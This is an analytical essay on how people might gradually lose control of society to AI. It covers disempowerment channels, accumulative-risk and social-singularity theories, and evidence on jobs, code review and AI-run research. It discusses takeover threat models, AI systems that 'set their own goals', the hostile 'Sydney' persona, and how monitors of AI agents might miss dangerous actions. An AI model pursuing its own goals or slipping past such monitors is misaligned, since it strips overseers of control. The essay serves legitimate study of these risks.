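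Relative political disempowerment could look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat its people as a risk to manage. Citizens would live under laws they could not understand without AI, and the authorities could stop a protest before it began.

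### Delegation of decisions

A company can hand over decisions to an AI system while keeping all its staff. This usually starts with decisions that are too numerous or too complicated for people to make well, such as which suppliers to use or which job applicants to interview. A manager asks the system for recommendations, finds that most are good, and begins to approve them without checking. Eventually the manager may no longer be able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

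The manager's empowerment hasn't fallen, because the manager can still say no and doing so still changes what happens. But like the person with the seven useless switches, a manager who can't tell which refusals would help can change things without being able to bring about a chosen result.

Skills can also disappear before a machine replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, and firms will have less reason to teach them. The resulting shortage of translators makes automation more attractive, even if the forecast overestimated the machines.

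### Speed beyond deliberation

People can lose influence over events that move too fast for them to discuss. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. Scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts would have reached the Moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

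MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that thinking, talking and voting would not speed up as much as technology. If they did, the same history would simply happen faster. A fairer comparison, they suggest, is a century of ordinary length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Legislatures have fixed calendars, and institutions often learn by making mistakes and correcting them over decades. If a regulator needs two years to write a rule for a product that firms replace every ten years, the rule is useful for eight. The rule would be out of date before it took effect if firms replaced the product every year.

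MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not once AI can do the work of human researchers. In their simple model, this requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Their conservative scenario has it growing about fivefold a year, or roughly ten-million-fold in ten years. That leaves a wide margin for slow experiments and equipment shortages, but the forecast depends on AI matching human researchers. They expect mathematics and computer science to move much faster than drug trials, so people would have more time to deliberate in some fields than in others.

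### Competition against human involvement

Competition can force firms to remove people in order to survive. Suppose that firms in an industry charge 100 for a product that costs them 97, including 5 for human review. One firm stops reviewing, so its costs fall to 92, and it cuts its price to 96. It now makes 4 on each sale instead of 3, while a rival that matches the price and keeps its reviewers loses 1. If that continues, only firms without reviewers will be left, even if every manager would have preferred to keep the reviewers.

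Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why AI could have such an advantage. A company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few comparable duties when they use AI. Foreign rivals put similar pressure on governments, especially in war, where the side that waits for human approval may fire second.

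This pressure exists only where human involvement costs more than it is worth to the firm. If the reviewers in the example caught errors that would have cost the firm 8 per sale, dropping the reviewers would be a mistake, and competition would favour firms that kept them. The danger is greatest when someone else bears the cost of the errors, or when the cost arrives years later.

### Influence over beliefs

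The fifth channel affects the aims and beliefs that people act on. Systems that produce and recommend content can use records of what holds people's attention, test many versions, and spread the ones that people watch longest or share most. Over time, more of people's views and wishes come from a process that selects for attention, whether or not the results are good for them.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Harmful ideas have always been able to spread, but only through people, and a community that followed a sufficiently destructive idea tended to fail, which stopped the idea from spreading further. AI could weaken this limit by creating and passing on ideas with little human help. It could also speed up the process, leaving people less time to learn to resist a harmful idea.

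Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' systems could then easily reproduce the personality. This shows that a cultural pattern can persist through machines, but people did most of the spreading, and developers now usually alter their models to prevent it. The researchers agree that Sydney did little harm.

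"Gradual Disempowerment" compares relative disempowerment in culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce and share more work, yet their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. Human culture might likewise flourish but have little influence beside a much larger machine culture. Under absolute disempowerment, people would no longer understand or benefit from most of culture, and networks of AI systems would use them as a resource in ideological conflicts that humans barely understood.

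### How the channels strengthen one another

Faster machines can increase the competitive pressure to remove human review. A day of review adds a tenth to a process that otherwise takes ten days. If machines do the rest in an hour, the review takes up 24 of the 25 hours, and a firm that keeps it is far slower than rivals that don't. Firms then delegate the review to machines as well, and people who no longer review anything lose the skill, which makes them easier to replace. Workers who lose their wages have less money for lobbying and legal action, while the companies that replaced them have more to spend on influencing the law and public opinion. People who have grown attached to AI companions may also oppose restrictions on them.

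Institutions can restrain each other, as when governments regulate markets. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can just as easily influence each other in harmful ways. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

They add that using one institution to correct another can shift the burden onto the institution making the correction. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living, which would give it more power over them. It would also have less reason to listen to them, because it would no longer depend on their taxes. Giving voters more direct power over the state would also give more direct control over policy to anything that manipulated public opinion.

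All these examples describe feedback that makes the problem worse. Jedlička objects that the account leaves out feedback that reduces it, such as organised opposition. The channels can strengthen one another, but whether they do so overall depends on how strongly people resist.

### Kasirzadeh on accumulating harms

Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that keep working but stop serving people. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how institutions could instead break down. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or permanent collapse. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing resources. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society over time until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

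A hospital with 20 spare beds can cope with an accident that injures 15 people. If two rounds of cuts each remove five of those beds, nothing seems to go wrong, but the same accident would now overwhelm the hospital. Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to economic, political and military systems that depend on one another. A small disturbance in one can spread to the others and grow, just as a trading error can set off a chain of automated sales. Once the accumulated damage passes a threshold, the whole system can change abruptly.

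She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices give hackers a way into larger networks. Fake material has made people unsure what to believe, and surveillance has made them afraid to speak freely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, distrust hampers attempts to restore order, and governments busy with crises at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The harms together cause a collapse that none of them could have caused alone, and no superior mind plans it at any stage.

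Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's societies are far more closely connected, and that the Covid-19 pandemic showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This supports the claim that a collapse could spread everywhere, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The second objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. She replies that the complexity makes her model more realistic, and she calls for monitoring and computer simulations to find the thresholds. This research is reasonable, but until someone does it, her scenario shows how a collapse could happen, not how likely it is.

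### Whether people could keep control

Kulveit and colleagues argue that owning the machines may not keep people in charge of them. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who pointed out that England's landed aristocracy was in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also doubt that owners could supervise AI labour that is too fast and complex for anyone to follow. Some automated companies might end up with no human owner in any practical sense.

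Millidge's example shows that ownership can fail to protect a particular group, but not that power could pass out of human hands altogether, because the aristocracy lost its power to other people. Even if the objection is right and a few thousand owners keep control of an automated economy, they would still have great agency while everyone else would lose most of theirs. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI.

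Voters might do better than owners, because a vote doesn't depend on having a job. An unemployed majority could still elect a government that taxed the machines. Kulveit and colleagues reply that rights have lasted partly because governments needed their people, and that rights would be easier to take away once governments no longer did. The evidence from rentier states is mixed. Norway stayed democratic as it grew rich on oil, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and it still relies on its citizens' work and taxes. No country has yet tested whether democracy can survive when the state doesn't need its citizens' work or taxes.

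People could also try to take back the decisions they have delegated. A company can switch off a system, and a legislature can require human approval for important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such rules but expect them to serve "mostly as stopgaps". Firms gain more by evading the rules as automation becomes more valuable, and a country that gives up automation may fall behind those that don't. They think lasting limits would need international cooperation.

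Such cooperation is possible in some industries. Airlines compete fiercely, but regulators around the world require at least two pilots in the cockpit of a large airliner, so no airline can undercut its rivals by removing one. The rule works because the authorities can easily check it and passengers care about safety. A rule that a person must consider each decision would be much harder to enforce, because a signature is weak evidence that the person did so. Withdrawal also requires people who still know how to do the work. Winner suggested that people temporarily disconnect parts of their technical systems to find out how dependent they had become.

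The most hopeful objection is that AI could give more power to the people it serves. An assistant that loyally pursued its user's aims would help an ordinary person understand a contract, compare political programmes or argue with a government department. Kulveit and colleagues agree that this could help, and their own proposals include AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they argue that loyal systems are not enough, because institutions can drift away from human interests even while every system does what its user asks. Each side in a lawsuit gains by hiring a loyal lawyer, but if both hire equally good ones, neither has an advantage and both have to pay.

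Loyal AI would therefore increase individual agency more reliably than collective agency. It could increase both if it helped people reach agreements and check that others kept them. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools now for making deals and decisions, but they warn against leaving every problem to later systems, because some problems will arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence does. Forethought gives power-sharing agreements as an example of something people can achieve only if they start before an intelligence explosion, since a party that is already far ahead has little reason to sign.

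## Whether society could break without superintelligence, and how this differs from the original thesis

Automation, delegation and competition could reduce human control even if no machine is more intelligent than people. Some writers therefore expect society to reach a singularity whether or not machine intelligence does. Several call this the "social singularity", but they use the phrase for very different events.

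### Three meanings of "social singularity"

Max Borders, an American libertarian writer, published *The Social Singularity* in 2018. Its subtitle, as given in Cato Unbound's *Max Borders*, says that decentralisation will let people "transcend politics" and "avoid the robot apocalypse". In a podcast interview, *Can We Evolve Beyond Government*, Borders defines the social singularity as the point when networks make cooperation so easy that people no longer need "monopolistic hierarchies", chiefly governments and conventional companies.

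Borders takes part of his argument from the study of complex systems. In a hierarchy, information passes upwards to a person who decides, and that person can take in only so much. If an organisation produces 200 questions a day and its head can consider 50, the head has to delegate the rest or ignore them. Borders thinks a hierarchy must change or die once its problems exceed this limit.

The other part concerns vested interests. A thousand taxi owners who each gain 10,000 a year from a limit on licences will fight to keep it, while a million passengers who each lose 10 will hardly notice. Borders argues that Uber reversed this balance by winning over many riders before cities had worked out its legal status, so that officials had more to lose by enforcing the old rules. He hopes people will escape governments in a similar way. *Should we look forward to the Social Singularity?* (2018), a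 review of the book, describes his aim as "polyarchy", in which people choose between competing providers of services such as schooling or health insurance without moving house, and pay them with money they once paid in tax. The review adds that Borders mixes what he wants with what he expects, as he admits.

This singularity would increase individual agency, because people could leave a system they disliked, but it could reduce collective agency. Suppose 100 people share their medical costs equally and pay 100 each. If the 50 healthiest, whose care costs only 40 each, leave to form their own scheme, the other 50 must pay 160 each. The original group can then no longer choose to share its costs, even though everyone who left chose freely.

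Pedersen uses the phrase to mean that people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about machines, which he expects to happen once AI produces surprises faster than people can process them. His most interesting evidence in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* is a finding in *Harvard Business Review* that companies were cutting jobs because of AI's potential, not its performance, which would mean the disruption began before the machines could do the work.

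Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, also gives expectations a central role. He defines the social singularity as a social discontinuity that people create because they anticipate or imagine a technological one. They start to act as if the technological threshold were already under way or bound to come. Their response must be strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed, so protest or slow regulation alone would not qualify.

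One example shows how the three meanings differ. If mass strikes led the major powers to agree to stop training larger AI models, and they enforced the agreement, Jedlička would call this a social singularity. Pedersen would count it as evidence against one, because people had made a coherent decision about machines and carried it out. Borders would see this as a setback, since governments would have become more powerful.

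### The assumption Jedlička finds in gradual accounts

Jedlička developed his concept while criticising accounts in which AI erodes human control step by step. He thinks they neglect "social mechanisms", which he defines as recurrent causal processes through which people, institutions and shared meanings affect how a technology spreads and what consequences it has. In a bank run, for example, customers' belief that a sound bank will fail can help cause its failure, because they withdraw their money.

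Jedlička argues that gradual accounts all assume that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose more and more power. He finds this stated openly in a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. The model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He also cites Krook, who predicted in the same year a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy. Jedlička makes the same charge against Kasirzadeh and against Kulveit and colleagues. He writes that the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

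The charge fits these two accounts less well. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that a triggering event brings about a sudden collapse, not a smooth decline. The central claim of Kulveit and colleagues is about what would happen if institutions stopped relying on people, and it could be true even if a war or a ban halted AI for decades.

However, Kulveit and colleagues also conclude that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". For that to be true, the condition must hold almost everywhere, and everyone who tries to reverse the process must fail. Jedlička is right that they need to explain why resistance would fail.

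### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which protesters destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of something similar in recent strikes over AI in the creative industries, hunger strikes against the most advanced AI research, and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

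Although these cases show that people resist, they don't show that resistance succeeds. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and both power looms and threshing machines later spread.

Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that all the precedents come from a world in which institutions needed people. That dependence left people some influence even when institutions behaved badly, and institutions that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Once employers no longer needed the strikers' labor, people might notice what was happening and still be unable to stop it.

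This reply applies to a time when machines have already replaced most workers, but Jedlička expects the reaction to come earlier. The timing matters in a toy model where the force of a protest depends on the share of workers who have lost their jobs, and so have a reason to protest, multiplied by the share still in work, who can strike. With 10 per cent of jobs gone, the product is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. It rises to 0.25 when half the jobs have gone and falls back to 0.09 when 90 per cent have. Anticipation would strengthen early protests, because people who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to strike while they still can.

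The opposite could happen if people grew richer as they lost influence, because they might see little to protest about until their leverage had gone. The outcome depends partly on whether people react to a loss of influence or only to a loss of income. Jedlička cites research on reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. This research suggests that some people would react to losing influence even if they were comfortable.

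But Jedlička also describes how people who grow up with sophisticated AI companions might later defend AI. In a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues, children formed strong bonds within days even with robots that could not speak, and the robots served as a source of security while the children were apart from their mothers. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", who depend on the AI economy for their living, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it, though nobody knows which side would be larger.

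### Many paths and one outcome

Early decisions can also shape what is possible later, which is called path dependence. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Jedlička expects some early decisions about AI to last in the same way, such as whether companies publish their models. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and political systems.

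Both points could equally support the people he criticises. Once companies had laid thousands of miles of track, changing the gauge was expensive, and institutions built around AI could become just as hard to change back. National differences may also do little to protect human agency. The Chinese Communist Party's tight control over AI keeps some people in charge of it but gives ordinary citizens no more say. Still, these differences weaken the claim that disempowerment would be global, because competition between states would have to overcome all of them.

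Jedlička concludes that the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described, because the future is more likely to branch than to follow a single gradual path. This is sound for each scenario in detail, but it doesn't make their common outcome unlikely. Suppose that ten histories are equally likely and that people lose control in seven of them. Each history has a 10 per cent chance, but the chance of losing control is 70 per cent. To show that disempowerment is improbable, Jedlička would have to show that most branches avoid it.

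He does not claim to have done so. He presents his framework as a wider set of scenarios, not a predictive model, and leaves the question of when each mechanism would be decisive to future research. This is a serious gap because, after the fact, attachment and reactance together could explain almost any public response. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them.

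### How a society could break suddenly

Jedlička puts social upheaval before the machine breakthrough, reversing the order found in many accounts of the singularity. If enough people fear a technological singularity, they may stop it, making the prediction self-defeating. If they fail, the technological singularity could still follow. Governments might even suppress the unrest and emerge stronger than before.

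A reaction of this kind could be abrupt. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who analysed crowds in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person riots alone. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, so an opinion survey would hardly distinguish them.

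A society could therefore break suddenly over AI even if every machine in it were less capable than a person. The same reasoning explains why Jedlička cannot say when a social singularity would come, since revolutions have often surprised even the people who took part in them.

Jedlička still needs to specify how much society must redirect AI for the change to count as a singularity, since the redirection could range from a rule that delays one product to a worldwide ban. If a singularity is a point at which existing models of human affairs fail, an uprising against AI would not obviously be one, because sociologists have models of uprisings and Jedlička bases his argument on them. He describes a political rupture whose date is unpredictable, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody could foresee or understand what came after it.

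### The "agentic automation singularity"

Automation alone could cause a different kind of break, according to *Three AI Futures*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*. It considers three forecasts: people merge with superintelligent machines, automation creates a utopia, or large numbers of autonomous AI agents provide useful services. It calls the first two unlikely, but treats an "Agentic automation singularity" as a disturbing threat and describes the danger as "human subjugation by uncaring machines". Such subjugation would not require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking.

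The article takes its four stages of automation from S. M. Sohn's *The Last AI of Humanity* (2024). AI first assists people in their jobs, then takes over business processes, then runs whole companies, and finally runs governments. Sohn expects this to bring abundance at almost no cost, with a basic income for people without work. *Three AI Futures* argues that the same stages could lead to subjugation, and that automation has already gone surprisingly far in each one.

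Its most persuasive examples come from customer service. Many companies now use automated systems that handle a few kinds of request, allow no exceptions and make it hard to reach a person. A customer who could once get any of four outcomes by explaining the problem to a clerk might now have only two available. The customer's empowerment has then fallen from 2 bits to 1, even though the system may be much less intelligent than the clerk.

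The article's other evidence is less relevant. It lists copyright disputes, data breaches and biased training data among the practices causing the drift. These can do serious harm, but the article doesn't explain how they transfer control from people to machines. Even in the customer service example, humans made the decision, since managers chose to save money and could hire the clerks back.

For humans to lose control, something has to prevent managers from reversing such decisions. The article predicts that AI systems in charge of large organisations will "set their own goals" where people don't oversee them, but it doesn't explain how they would come to do so. Competition and the loss of human skills, which Kulveit and colleagues emphasise, would explain why managers could not restore oversight. With that addition, the argument holds even if machines have no goals of their own. For example,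 a system can keep applying an outdated rule to people after everyone who knew how to change it has left.

### The original thesis and the agency version

The "agency version" of the singularity is the claim that people could lose their ability to direct society even if no one creates a superhuman mind. Kulveit and colleagues, Pedersen and *Three AI Futures* all describe forms of it. Borders does not, because he expects people to gain freedom. Jedlička's social singularity may or may not fit the claim, since a successful movement to restrict AI would be an exercise of human agency.

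| | Original thesis | Agency version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The creation of minds greater than human | The replacement of people in work and decisions, under competitive pressure |
| Necessary premises | Such minds are possible, people will create them, and they will drive progress far faster than people can | Machines can take over most roles, institutions then stop needing people, and attempts to reverse this fail |
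| Tempo | Possibly days or months after the first superhuman mind | Years or decades, perhaps with a sudden collapse |
| What ends | The era in which humans are the most capable minds | People's influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| What would count as evidence | Machines that surpass people at all intellectual work and design better successors | Votes, strikes and refusals that no longer change what institutions do |
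| What could prevent it | A technical barrier to superhuman minds; Vinge doubted that laws could | Essential tasks that only people can do, enforceable limits on delegation, or effective resistance |

Neither thesis implies the other. Good's docile ultraintelligent machine would have superhuman intelligence, but people would still control it. Suppose a parliament asks such a machine how to end a drought. The machine offers ten plans, explains the likely effects of each and favours none. The parliament chooses one, changes its mind halfway through, and the machine stops. The members may not understand how the plan works, and machines now do all the inventing, but the outcome still depends on what people choose.

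This case satisfies the original thesis only if the "human era" means the period in which people are the most capable minds. If it means the period in which people are in control, an obedient machine would not end it. Vinge doesn't settle the question. He called the idea of a willing servant a thousand times as capable as its owner "a wonderful one", and wrote that it would create "a new universe we never really understood". He therefore allowed that people might not understand the world even if the machine obeyed them, although he doubted that anyone could keep such a servant obedient. He also considered a version in which people who had not enhanced themselves would have only "the appearance of being masters". People would really be in control only if the machine stopped when the parliament changed its mind, and had not chosen the ten plans to steer the result.

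People could lose control of their society without superintelligence. Suppose a country has no machine more intelligent than a competent person, but hands its tax office, courts, benefits and hospitals to separate AI systems. Each does its one job about as well as an average official and costs much less. The systems depend on one another's records, and the officials who understood the work retire without successors. Voters then elect a government that promises new rules for benefits. When ministers introduce the rules, the tax and court systems reject the altered records and payments stop. Nobody knows how to change all the systems together, so the ministers restore the old rules within a week and the election makes no lasting difference.

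This network falls far short of Good's ultraintelligent machine because it can't even revise its own rules. That counts against calling the network as a whole a superhuman mind, even though Vinge thought that large networks might "wake up". A system can also thwart everyone in it without being intelligent, as a traffic jam does.

The two theses are harder to separate in practice. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI that can replace people in almost every role, and systems that capable might also fulfil Vinge's thesis. A society that has lost control of its institutions would also find it harder to stop the creation of superhuman minds, and such minds would make it easier for institutions to do without people.

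### Where Vinge's essay and von Neumann's remark fit

Much of the agency version already appears in Vinge's 1993 essay. He predicted that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite, and that true technological unemployment would finally arrive. He expected this before the singularity, as a symptom of its approach. He thought bans would fail because every advance in automation brings an "economic, military, even artistic" advantage, which is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

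The closest overlap is Vinge's quotation of Drexler, who suggested that governments with a technology as powerful as nanotechnology might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". More than thirty years later, Kulveit and colleagues based much of their argument about the state on the same idea. Vinge also warned that software for group decisions would, in politics, only reinforce the power of whoever wrote the rules, and he reported a reviewer's worry that enhancing individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite".

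Vinge treats these as signs of the singularity or as reasons why nobody could prevent it, and he makes superhuman intelligence the cause. He also disagrees with Jedlička about the effect of anticipation. Vinge expected the idea of the singularity to spread until it was commonplace, but he thought progress would continue even if every government was in "deadly fear" of it. Jedlička thinks fear on that scale could be enough to stop progress. Who is right depends on whether rival states could make and enforce an agreement, which doesn't depend on how intelligent the machines are.

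Von Neumann's remark is closer to the social version, since it concerns faster technical progress and changes in how people live, not a new kind of mind. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, because "the interests of humanity may change" and people might think about quite different things. Ulam does not say that the two remarks come from the same conversation.

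Jedlička treats the remark as an early example of the view that links a technological breakthrough, such as an intelligence explosion, to a social transformation. This reads too much into the remark, which refers only to accelerating progress and not to any particular breakthrough. The remark also doesn't fully express the agency version, because human affairs could lose their familiar form if people lost control of them, if a war destroyed them, or if people chose to live differently.

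## What has been measured about human control

Nobody appears to systematically track whether votes, strikes and refusals still change what institutions do. Researchers and AI companies have instead measured employment, code review, AI research, personal advice and persuasion, which correspond roughly to the ways people might lose control. Each measurement supports the agency version of the event horizon idea only if a different result would have counted against it.

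### Employment

The claim that employers are ceasing to need people would be weaker if employment and pay held steady for workers of every age in the jobs most exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. A 2025 version of the paper put the gap for young workers at 16 per cent.

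The 19 per cent figure is relative, so it doesn't give the number of jobs lost. The gap would be the same if employment in exposed jobs had stayed level while other employment grew by 23 per cent.

Economists also disagree about the cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) used more than ten million LinkedIn profiles to measure how long graduates took to get their first job. People who graduated from 2022 onwards took longer to find AI-exposed jobs, but the decline began months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. AI chatbots therefore can't have started the decline, although they could have prolonged it. EPI's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market, because unemployment has risen over three years for young Americans both with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more likely to do exposed work. However, comparing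 such broad groups could miss an effect in a few occupations.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) describes a change in who does work exposed to AI. The numbers of workers under 30 and workers without degrees fell, while the number of graduates rose. Workers aged 30 to 49 earned about 3 per cent more per hour in real terms. But unemployment among graduates from these occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points, so more graduates were losing jobs even as more were finding them.

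The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. The evidence up to mid-2026 therefore counts against general replacement of workers. It is consistent with replacement that starts with junior jobs, which could matter later because experienced staff all start as junior staff. None of these figures measures bargaining power. Workers can keep their jobs and still lose the ability to win anything by striking, so labour's share of output, or the concessions that strikes win, would come closer to measuring the loss of agency.

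### Review of AI-written code

Software companies keep detailed records of who changes a program and who checks the change. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before the programmer merges it into the main program. If people were keeping up with AI, they would still review the same share of changes, with the same care, as output grew.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

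AI may not have caused all of this growth. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used coworkers whose AI use had not changed to account for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are of the exact amount, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

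Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without commenting stayed at around half.

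People nevertheless reviewed more pull requests than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. At the reported rates, people reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the later 310. The number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91 to 85 per cent. These measures are coarse and could miss security holes, outages or code that nobody can maintain. He and colleagues add that the merge rate means little once the checks have become more lenient. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so its experience is probably closer to an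 upper bound than to the industry average.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers many more organisations (224), but only their open-source AI projects. As a rough measure of human attention, it uses whether someone other than a pull request's author reviewed it. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very active people produced it.

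Among "fleet operators", who run many agents, the review rate fell from only about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Part of the difference between this group and others therefore predates the agents, which makes the low rate weaker evidence than it appears that human attention declines as automation increases.

Another study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing submitted about two-thirds of them, and projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than similar work by core members. The pattern was reversed for work done without AI.

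Fewer reviews mean fewer chances to object, but the number of reviews does not measure whether an objection would have changed anything. A reviewer may read every line and approve without comment, and an author may merge a change despite a reviewer's comments.

### AI research

Good's intelligence explosion would begin in AI research, so the role people still play there is especially important. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from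 under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, so Anthropic was using its own product to grade its own product. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is particularly important because about 64 per cent of the work was at AL3. If the rating model had put a tenth of that work on the wrong side of the boundary, the index would be off by about six points. An error of that size could not explain the index's rise from 1 to 26, so the direction of change is more believable than the exact figure.

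Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 of its agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and a person reviews about 50 of them. Staff also supervise the agents they start themselves, so these 50 are only part of the human oversight.

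The low number of blocked actions might mean that the agents rarely tried anything dangerous, or that the monitor often missed it when they did. Anthropic could distinguish the two by planting known harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. Outsiders may soon be able to check such claims. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees.

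OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often staff intervened in agents' work. Over the previous six months, they had intervened at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities.

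A high intervention rate can mean that researchers are directing the work or that the agents can't manage alone. A researcher who stops an agent because it is pursuing the wrong question is exercising control, while one who supplies a missing password when the agent asks is only helping. As agents improve, they should need less help, so the rate would fall even if people kept all their control. The rate would be a better measure of control if OpenAI separately counted the cases in which a person overruled an agent and the project then changed course. Frequent cases of that kind would be good evidence that people were still in charge.

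The figure for planning has a different weakness, which is that a decision's importance has little to do with its share of the text. A decision to abandon one line of research may take ten words and determine what agents do for a month.

### Personal judgement

Anthropic has also studied how its customers use Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. It would have been evidence against a loss of agency if disempowering conversations had been rare, if the people who had them had rated them poorly, or if they had become less common over time.

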